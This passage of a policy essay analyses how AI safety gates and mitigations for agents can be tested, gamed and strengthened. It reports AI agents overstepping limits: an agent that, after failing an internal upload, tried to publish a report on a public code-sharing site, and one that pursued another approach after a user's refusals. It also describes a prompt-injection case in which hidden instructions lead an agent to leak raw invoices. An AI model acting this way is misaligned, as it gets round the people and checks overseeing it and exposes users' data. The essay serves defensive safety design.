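It also matters when a waiting period starts. Suppose a company plans to launch a product 30 days after its model is ready. A 14-day wait that begins when the model is ready changes nothing, because the company already planned to wait longer. If the wait instead begins when the company hands over its finished mitigation, it guarantees time for checking, but it leaves only 16 days to build the mitigation unless the launch is delayed. A rule-writer who wanted more careful checks could then rule out safeguards that are more robust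 but take longer to build.

Time without assigned tasks may work better than a wait full of scheduled tests. Kuutila and colleagues describe a large software company that stopped coding after several weeks of development and gave teams free time to review their work and deal with surprises. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. This was only one company, and its aim was punctuality rather than safety. But a team that finds a hole in a safeguard on day 13 also needs time to fix it, and it would not have that time if the wait ended on day 14 regardless of the test results.

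Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for drug regulators. One is to limit the approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months. The other is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before the end of the year or a holiday would get one more review afterwards, before going on sale. An AI company could copy the holding tank by having someone re-examine a safeguard after the planned launch date but before the public gets the model. The company would have to accept a later launch, and it would need a reviewer who was free to reverse the decision.

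Postponing a legal deadline, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, creates slack only for companies that start work well before the new date. In one case, Anthropic has avoided setting a date by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That leaves no deadline to rush for, but someone still has to decide when the filters are good enough. Any pressure to launch then falls on the people making that decision, who work for the company that wants to release the model.

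## Testing whether a claimed mitigation works

An assessor, who may be a regulator, a customer or a colleague of the people who built the safeguard, has to find out what a mitigation does, since its existence is rarely in doubt. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong. They work best in order, because there is no point in trying to defeat a mitigation that makes no difference even when it is on.

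| Check | Evidence that is enough | What a token mitigation typically shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the condition the measure removes | A claim specific enough for a test to prove it false | "Protection against prompt injection", with no condition named |
| 2. Compare the risk with the measure on and off | Results of the same attacks in both states, and the share of legitimate work that still gets through | A low attack rate with the measure on and nothing to compare it with |
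| 3. Attack the deployed version | Repeated failure by skilled people who know how the measure works and have time to adapt | Success against a list of old attacks, perhaps on a prototype |
| 4. Look for another route to the same harm | Tests that set a harmful goal and leave the path open | A blocked email tool beside an unrestricted web browser |
| 5. Check for shared failures | A record of which attacks beat each safeguard, alone and together | Two filters that use the same language model |
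| 6. Return later | Repeat tests on the live product without warning | A dated certificate or a screenshot of a setting |

### Naming the condition and measuring the difference

If a developer says that a list of permitted destinations removes an agent's outbound channel, the assessor should first put the claim in a testable form, such as "no data can leave the product except to these twelve addresses". The claim should cover the whole product, because a claim about one component leaves out whatever the other components can send.

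The second check compares the risk with and without the measure. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argue that AI companies should test for dangerous abilities both before and after adding safeguards. They found that most companies reported only one of the two tests. A model that looks safe after mitigation may have good safeguards, or it may know too little to be dangerous. In the second case, the result doesn't show whether the safeguards would work on a more capable model. The test without safeguards also shows how much harm to expect if someone gets round them.

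In one illustration, researchers tested four models on their knowledge of hazardous chemistry and their responses to dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 55% and 45% on knowledge. Judged by compliance alone, o1 looks much like Claude and Gemini, but it depends more on its safeguards because it knows more. The researchers chose their pass marks arbitrarily. They also had no access to the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions too mild to trigger a refusal. An outside assessor will often need a similar workaround unless the developer supplies a version without the mitigation.

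For an agent, the assessor can run the same attacks with the list off and with it on. If 60 of 200 attacks steal data with the list off and 12 do with it on, the list cuts successful attacks by 80%. If only one attack succeeds with the list off and none with it on, the assessor learns almost nothing about the list.

Anthropic's tests of auto mode, its automated approval system, can't show how much auto mode added, because almost all attacks failed even without it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attacks succeeded with auto mode on, and that only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards.

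### Attacking the deployed version

Published input filters have often failed against attackers who adapted, so testing a filter only on familiar attacks makes it look better than it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have. The report also warns that results may depend on how closely a test matches real use, including the available tools and rate limits.

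A developer will normally fix whatever the testers find, so the testers need attacks the developer hasn't seen for the second round. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode this way, showing Anthropic one set of successful attacks and keeping another set back. After Anthropic strengthened the system, auto mode caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

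Anthropic had evidently done more than block the attacks it had seen. But even a hidden set of attacks doesn't adapt to the improvements, as a determined attacker would. The 720 attacks had a similar limitation, because the testers had tuned them against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7.

No test can prove that a mitigation is unbreakable, so the assessor should record how much effort went into trying to break it. For example, "two specialists tried to break it for three weeks and failed" is much more useful than "passed".

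### Other routes, shared failures and later visits

An agent that finds one route blocked may try another, even with no attacker involved. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An assessor can test for this by blocking the usual route, giving the agent a task that needs it, and watching the network to see what the agent tries next.

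Forbidden content can also leave by a permitted route. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then offers to send to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the assessor has to trace what went into the file to catch this.

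An assessor looking for shared failures needs to know which attacks beat each safeguard. Suppose two filters each miss 20 of the same 100 attacks. If their failures were independent, about four attacks would get past both. If 15 get past both, the second filter has reduced the successful attacks only from 20 to 15. The assessor can find this number by testing each filter separately and counting the attacks that beat both.

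The last check is to repeat the tests later, since safeguards can weaken as attackers find new methods. A measure also may not be running everywhere. For example, tests of Anthropic's public products would not have revealed that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors. If the logs contain no recent blocks, the measure may have stopped working or nobody may have attacked. Testers can send a harmless attack to find out whether the measure still works.

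### Human approval as a worked case

Approval prompts are an attractive way to lift a safety gate because they are easy to build. But a prompt is useful only if the person who sees it will refuse dangerous actions, and a developer who shows only that the prompt appears has not shown this.

Approval rates alone can't show whether human review works either. Anthropic says that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Careful users could approve that many, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only 1% of requests were dangerous. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they will push back on some requests, though a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command.

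Planted dangerous requests give a proper comparison. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of them, a smaller reduction than the 20% from the input filter in the worked example. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them dangerous, and varied what the reviewers saw:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
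|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information accounts for most of the improvement. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the 95% interval for its effect runs from 19.7 percentage points better to 3.8 worse. The volunteers were probably more alert than a working developer, who may see one dangerous request among hundreds of harmless ones. That could partly explain why they refused 45% of dangerous requests with the plainest prompt, while Anthropic's testers refused far fewer.

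An attacker who knows about the approval prompt can hide the harm where the reviewer won't see it. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it permits whatever the script contains. Of the paper's 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). Reports of damage can't be used to estimate how often approval prompts prevented it.

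Users also create other ways around a gate. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules would allow almost anything. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". The agent may also look for a way around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee describes refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

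Approval prompts also become less effective over time. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share of users with rules that bypass the prompts was rising by about one percentage point a week.

### When the reviewer repeats the machine's mistake

People tend to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. A human reviewer can therefore be less independent of the agent than they seem. If the reviewer repeats the agent's error, the result is a common-cause failure.

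*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

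*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, found that experience offered more protection. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the contrast is imprecise.

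Training didn't stop doctors from being misled by faulty AI advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than those with sound advice. Participants were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

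Some experiments find no such deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the answer, so part of the effect may come from having little reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The participants in all these studies judged advice rather than approving an agent's actions, so the effects may not be the same size for approvals.

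### What makes approval a real barrier

Reviewers can read every request only if there are few of them. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests take nearly two hours, and ten take less than six minutes. Few developers will spend two hours a day reviewing requests, so approval can be a serious safeguard only for a small number of important actions.

The reviewer also needs to see what the action will do. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and links to the evidence. This information should come from a separate record of events, because an agent misled by an attacker may misdescribe its own work. If the details change after approval, the system should check again. Even so, both of their fuller displays let through seven of 30 dangerous requests that depended on a chain of steps.

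The organisation reviewers work in matters as much as the screen they use. A reviewer whose manager counts approvals per hour has a reason to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says reviewers must know that they may overrule the system, have trained on cases where it was wrong, and be able to refuse without harming their careers.

General awareness of risk seems to have less effect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, perhaps because people who use agents more freely also see more incidents.

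An assessor can test reviewers by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests in their ordinary work, including late in long sessions. If reviewers refuse 27 out of 30, the 95% interval for their true refusal rate is about 73% to 98%. That would be a real barrier, though automatic blocking may work better. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software stop actions directly, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

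### Signs across many filings

A regulator who receives hundreds of filings can't run six checks on each. Patterns across the filings can suggest where to look, but each of them also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just past the line | Someone adjusted the figures until they passed | Developers improved the product until it met the standard, then stopped | Repeat a random sample of the tests |
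| Nearly everyone uses the same cheapest measure | The gate gives credit for a measure that does little | The cheapest measure is also good value | Compare the risk with the measure on and off |
| Measures appear in the last days before launch | Developers wanted something to show the assessor | Teams turn on a finished safeguard once the rest of the product is stable | Check when work on it began |
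| Products get new labels but do not change | Developers redescribed them to escape the gate | The old label was wrong, or the regulator clarified a definition | Compare how customers use the product before and after |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 filings, 100 describe token measures, and one of these signs appears in 60% of the token filings and 20% of the honest ones. The regulator would flag 60 token filings and 180 honest ones. Retesting the flagged filings would find a token measure one time in four, compared with one in ten if the regulator retested filings at random, so it would need fewer tests to find each one. But three-quarters of the flagged developers would have done nothing wrong, so a sign justifies another test but not a penalty.

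### Who chooses and pays the assessor

All these checks assume that the assessor wants to find the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

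The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
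- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. The back-checks put 59% of factories over the limit, compared with 7% in the audits. Clustering just below the limit, the first sign in the table, could plausibly have been innocent. Factories might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level they could barely meet, but in either case the back-checks would have found the same clustering.

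Audit prices also indicated that some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

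Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary), mostly in waste water. Part of this drop comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance, so counting only passes and failures would have missed most of the benefit.

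Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes also support one another. With back-checks alone, for example, factories could still choose their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

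An AI gate could copy most of this by drawing testers at random from a qualified pool, paying them centrally and having a second team repeat a fifth of their work. New York's Comptroller did something like a back-check on the city's reviews of hiring software, and found far more potential problems than the city had. Paying testers for accuracy would need more care, because two good teams of attackers may find different flaws in a safeguard, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. A bonus for agreement could penalize the team that found more, so it would be better to reward each flaw that the second team can reproduce.

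Someone also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment, so the auditors' readings could have serious consequences. An honest assessment of an AI safeguard would probably have less effect if nobody could delay the launch.

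## Writing a gate that rewards robust mitigation

Honest test results change little if the rule treats every measure alike. In the worked example, a developer who bears none of the harm passes a plain gate with the input filter (which cuts the risk by 20%) instead of the list of permitted destinations (80%). Other rules lead to other choices:

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's cost | Cost including all harm |
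|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gate | Installs the filter | $0.17m | $1.77m |
| The measure must cut the risk by 75% | Builds the list | $0.90m | $1.30m |
| The measure must cut the risk by 85% | Separates the data | $3.60m | $3.70m |
| The developer pays for all expected harm | Builds the list | $1.30m | $1.30m |
| Two barriers, which fail independently | Builds the filter and the list | $0.92m | $1.24m |
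| Two barriers, but the filter adds nothing | Builds the filter and the list | $0.92m | $1.32m |
| Two barriers, and two similar filters count | Installs two filters | $0.19m | $1.79m |

The 85% floor and the rule that counts two similar filters both do worse than the plain gate, so a sensible kind of rule can still give a bad result if its details are wrong.

### A floor on tested effectiveness

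The simplest fix is to give credit to a mitigation only if it cuts the risk by a set amount when testers attack the deployed version. Requiring a 75% cut excludes the filter and lets the developer choose the cheapest option that passes, so the rule-writer doesn't need to know what each option costs.

The rule-writer needs a rough idea of what is achievable. If the gate required an 85% cut in risk, even the filter and the list together would fail, because at best they cut it by 84% (1 − 0.8 × 0.2). Only data separation would pass, and the developer would have to either drop the product or spend $3.6 million to prevent $1.9 million of expected harm. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's thresholds. He thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and that people who find a safeguard unreasonable may try hard to meet the letter of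 the rule and not its spirit.

A floor can also be too low. In the model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a floor cannot backfire if it is at least as high as the safety level companies would reach without regulation. A rule-writer should therefore find out what careful developers already do before setting the floor.

Developers can game a floor by repeating a small test until a mitigation passes by luck. Suppose a mitigation really stops 70% of attacks and the floor is 75%. It has about a 42% chance of passing a test with 20 attacks. A developer who runs five such tests and reports the best one has about a 93% chance of passing. In a single test with 200 attacks, the chance falls to about 7%. The rule should therefore set a minimum test size and make developers register each test before they run it.

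Another defence is to set the pass mark above the level the rule-writer wants. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises a result by the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta, who studied applicants who can falsify a test's inputs at some cost. In their model, the best pass mark is higher than the true requirement. The drawback is that even qualified applicants must make an extra effort to pass.

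### Two independent barriers

A rule that requires two barriers protects against a flaw that testers missed in one of them. The cheapest acceptable pair in the example is the filter and the list. The filter adds $20,000 and no delay if the developer builds both in parallel. If the two barriers fail independently, the yearly chance of a theft falls from 10% to 1.6%, which leaves $0.32 million of expected harm.

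The list leaves $400,000 of expected harm and the filter costs $20,000, so the filter pays for itself if it stops at least 5% of the attacks that get past the list. This low threshold applies only if there are enough engineers to build both at once. If one small team builds them in turn, the extra three days of delay bring the total to $1.39 million, which is worse than using the list alone even if the two barriers are fully independent.

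The obvious way to game this rule is to install the same weak barrier twice. Two filters based on the same language model cost $190,000 and may stop no more attacks than one. The rule should therefore base credit on how few attacks get past both barriers, not on how many barriers there are. It should also let a developer pass with a clean removal alone, once testers have confirmed it.

### Duties that fall with residual risk

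A floor gives a developer no reason to exceed it. One remedy is to replace the single verdict with steps, so that duties lighten as the residual risk falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one developer's framework that works roughly this way. At low risk, the company releases the system and monitors it. If the company identifies a risk, it either limits the system to authorised users or withholds it until safeguards are added. At high risk, the company doesn't release the system.

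Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer must run monthly outside tests, costing $900,000 a year, if the annual chance of theft is above 5%. A chance between 1% and 5% requires one test costing $100,000, and a lower chance requires none. The filter leaves an 8% chance and the list 2%, so the developer pays $1.07 million in all with the filter and $1.00 million with the list. The list is cheaper only because it saves $800,000 in testing, which is more than the $730,000 it adds in work and delay. Testing also uses real resources, so unless it prevents some harm itself, it raises the total cost of the list, including harm, from $1.30 million to $1.40 million.

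Every step is a notch, so a developer whose agent has a 5.1% chance of theft could save $800,000 a year by reducing that to 4.9%, or by finding a tester who will report 4.9%. More and smaller steps would weaken the incentive at each one, but they would require finer measurements than most testers can make.

Current company frameworks are far less precise than that. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the providers’ thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Steps written this way would let the developer decide which one applied.

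Economic theory doesn't clearly favour graded rules over all-or-nothing ones. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a minimum standard and adding a reward for models that exceed it by more than their rivals do. It treats this as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays whether or not it wins, because a developer can't recover what it spent on safety. In the paper's mathematical model and its tests, rather than in a regulator's trial of the scheme, compliance rose by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules.

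*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) supports combining a broad grade with exact scores. In one of its examples, the best rating gives everyone from about the 6th to the 71st percentile the same grade and reports exact results for everyone else. The designer wants to help people who find good results harder to achieve, and the shared grade covers more of them as the difference in difficulty grows. A rule-writer worried about small firms might use one broad middle grade, penalize very poor safeguards and reward very good ones.

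In the simulations of China's tax break, a sharp threshold worked better than a smooth credit when relabelling was common. No field trial appears to have compared graded and all-or-nothing rules for safeguards, so a rule-writer should choose mainly by how well testers can measure residual risk. If testers can tell only "weak" from "strong", a developer's place on a six-step scale would depend mostly on luck.

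### Credit that expires

A safeguard may stop working after the gate has lifted. Suppose it has a 3% chance each month of failing unnoticed. The chance that it still works is about 91% after three months, but only about 69% after a year. If credit for the safeguard expires after a fixed time, someone has to check whether it still works.

Changes to an agent, as well as the passage of time, are sensible triggers for reassessment. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, tell organisations to reassess an agent when its abilities, tools or setting change, for example when it gains a new integration or access to more data.

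Requiring a new test when a system is updated can discourage good updates, since developers may put off even those that fix security holes. The rule could let security fixes go ahead at once and require the test within a few weeks. With a fixed expiry date, developers can fix up the safeguard just before the date and neglect it for the rest of the year. Choosing the test date at random within a window takes the tester little extra effort and makes this much harder.

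### Closing exits in advance

A rule-writer can also remove the ways out that developers are most likely to abuse. The AI Act does this when it denies its exemption to any listed system that profiles people. The writer of a security gate could specify that human approval never lifts the verdict for an agent that can move money. Assessors need no testing capacity to apply such a clause, since they only have to establish a fact about the system. The clause will catch some harmless systems, and developers will argue about the definition, as they probably will over what counts as profiling.

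Clauses against splitting and relabelling require the assessor to consider what the parts do together and how customers use the product. But a joint assessment may produce many false alarms, as it did when Wang and colleagues scanned pairs of agent add-ons. Suppliers also can't foresee every combination their customers will make. It would be fairer to hold a developer responsible for the combinations it sells, recommends or sets up by default, and the customer responsible for the rest. A determined company could then leave customers to connect the last parts themselves, so the assessor would have to read the installation guide as well as the code.

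### A rule that flags any one danger

The ARC framework reverses the logic of a conjunctive gate. Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data are, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, and so does full autonomy:

high-risk = D1 or D2 or ... or D12 or full autonomy

To leave the top tier, a developer has to bring every score below 3. If each of the twelve dimensions is rated high or not high, there are 4,096 combinations, and at most one is outside the top tier. A conjunctive gate with the same twelve conditions would put only one combination in the top tier.

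The framework is designed so that several low scores can't offset one high score. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tool that supports medical or financial decisions. Its average score is only 1.42, but it uses regulated data, so it lands in the top tier. They also calculate an average for every agent, supposedly to separate low risk from medium, but the average never changes the result because an agent counts as low-risk only if all its scores are 1, which makes its average 1 as well.

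In the worked example, ARC would stop the developer from lifting the gate with the easy mitigation, but it would also remove most of the reward for the better one. The list of destinations might lower the agent's score for outbound routes, but an agent that handles regulated data would stay in the top tier anyway, so its developer would get no relief for a safeguard that prevents 80% of the harm. Good safeguards would have to come from the duties attached to that tier, which include outside validation and continuous monitoring. ARC seems better suited to deciding which agents need a careful examination than to deciding which safeguards should shorten that examination.

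It may also select too many agents. Liu and colleagues' illustrative scores rate four of seven kinds of agent as high-risk, three as medium and none as low. An organisation with ten testers and a hundred agents would still need a way to choose among the high-risk ones. None of the twelve dimensions measures exposure to untrusted content, the part of the lethal trifecta that creates a risk of attack and not just of accidents.

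Under a rule like this, developers who want to game the gate would turn to the scores. The framework's own illustration, a purchasing agent, shows how easily a score could be set too low. The agent gets a 1 for the power to act, the score for systems that only read or advise, even though Liu and colleagues describe such agents as carrying out purchases and payments. The scoring guide assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would have moved the agent from medium risk to high. Nobody had anything to gain from the lower score in this case. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring among the framework's main limitations.

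ARC also gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so a developer can't hide a dangerous agent among harmless ones. But it doesn't account for the agents' combined abilities, so two medium-risk agents remain medium-risk even if they could do something together that neither could do alone.

### Liability for the harm that remains

A developer that pays for all the expected harm chooses the list even without a floor, test or second barrier. Liability also covers dangers that the rule-writer never listed. But it works only if the developer stays liable after passing the gate. A safe harbour that removed liability from anyone with an approved measure would bring back the incentive to choose the filter.

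Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that an audit under it will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A good audit can therefore help a company in court without making it immune, which seems about right for a measure whose quality is uncertain.

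Liability fails when the developer can't pay. Suppose the company in the example has only $5 million in assets. A theft would cost other people $20 million, but the company can lose at most a quarter of that, so its s is at most 0.25, below the 0.61 at which it would prefer the list. It would need about $12.2 million in assets before liability alone changed its choice. Compulsory insurance can solve this problem if the insurer charges companies less when they choose the list. Rule-writers should also expect some companies to put their riskiest product into a subsidiary with little money.

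Victims must also be able to trace the harm to the agent that caused it. A customer whose files appear online may discover which agent leaked them, but a stranger who receives spam almost certainly won't find out which agent sent it.

### Random inspection and penalties

Inspections with penalties can make a developer with no liability behave as though it had some. The filter saves such a developer $730,000. If inspectors visit one product in ten and always recognise a weak safeguard, the penalty has to exceed $7.3 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that saving. With 15 days of slack, the saving falls to $130,000 and the penalty only has to exceed $1.3 million. A rule-writer who can't get large penalties through a legislature might therefore do better to let developers submit their safeguards early, so that the work doesn't delay the launch.

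The penalty without slack rises to about $44 million if inspectors recognise only one weak safeguard in six, roughly the rate that New York's audit suggested for the city's reviews. A low legal maximum is just as damaging, because under New York's highest yearly fine of $547,500, the filter would be worth installing even if inspectors caught it every time.

There is good evidence that random inspection improves safety in ordinary workplaces. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that state safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs at the inspected workplaces. The researchers found no effect on employment,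 sales or company survival.

That result applies only partly here. A workplace inspector can see a missing machine guard and order the owner to fit one, but a weak filter may look like a strong one until someone spends a week attacking it. The study also measured the effect of being inspected, not how the possibility of inspection influenced employers' choice of safeguards.

Inspectors can target some visits and choose others at random. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme that targeted workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. Inspectors should find more problems per visit this way. But if the target list depends on what developers report about themselves, a developer can avoid a visit by reporting less, so some visits should always be random.

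### Objections to strict rules

Strict rules may discourage developers from looking for hazards or admitting to them. Suppose the developer discovers a serious hole in the list after building it, and reporting the hole would mean ten days offline at a cost of $500,000. If an inspector has a 10% chance of finding the hole, staying silent is cheaper unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $5 million. If the developer can instead keep running with tighter limits while it fixes the problem, at a cost of perhaps $100,000, the penalty only needs to exceed $1 million. Reducing the cost of reporting is often easier than raising the penalty. Developers might launch with holes they already know about and report them the next day, so the leniency should cover only hazards found after launch.

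Small firms have a stronger complaint, because a test costs the same whether a product has a hundred customers or a million. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation would leave most of them out. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Written out, this is another conjunctive gate:

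covered = large model and (high revenue or high research spending)

A company just under both financial limits is exempt, however capable its model is. This may be acceptable for the disasters the proposal covers, since few small firms can afford to train highly capable models. The exemption would work poorly for agents, because a three-person company can rent a powerful model and connect it to a hospital's records. A better way to help small firms would be to let them reuse already-tested components, such as a standard tool for blocking outbound connections. They would then pay only to show that they had installed the components properly.

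Strict rules can also block useful products, as the 85% floor would. Liu and colleagues consider this objection to ARC and give the example of software that listens to consultations in the British health service, which has greatly improved efficiency despite its high-risk features. They reply that strict rules will lead to better innovation in the long run, because developers who learn of a high-risk feature early can build guardrails around it. That may be true of some products, but they offer no evidence that it is true in general. A more practical answer is to let a developer who can't meet the floor launch to fewer users or with less sensitive data. If the agent in the example held only a tenth of the records and a theft cost a tenth as much, launching with no safeguard would cost society $200,000 a year in expected harm, which is less than the cost of building the list and waiting for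 it.

The last common objection is that any test becomes a target. A filter that stops 20% of attacks could score 100% if its developer had taught it to block the 200 attacks in a fixed test. If the tester instead draws at random from a pool of 1,000 attacks and the developer has prepared for 200 of them, the filter's expected score is 36% (20% + 80% × 20%), far below the floor. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) analyses this contest between a tester who picks questions at random and a test-taker who can memorise a limited number of answers. *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, however, finds no value in randomness in its model, so the benefit depends on how people cheat and is probably largest when they prepare for particular questions. Random selection also doesn't cover attacks missing from the pool, so the tester has to keep adding new ones.

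### The case for reports instead of gates

Some people would rather have companies publish what they know about their risks than make them pass a gate. Karnofsky came to this view partly because admitting a danger had such serious consequences under Anthropic's old thresholds. A published report can also cover dangers that a gate's conditions leave out.

He has seen reports restrain a company. After Anthropic published an account of its safeguards against weapons misuse, staff who wanted to relax a safeguard often said they would have to explain the change in the next update. He concedes that nothing in the policy forces a report to be good. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on the worst.

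A similar argument lies behind SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma for lawmakers. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence for later rules. They don't see the law as final, and they want government bodies to verify what companies disclose.

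Critics reply that reports with no consequences change little. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose ruinous fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be outmatched or to end up applying for jobs at the companies they watch. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have alarmed the public and perhaps moved governments to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report saying that the risk is unacceptable and the company is going ahead anyway.

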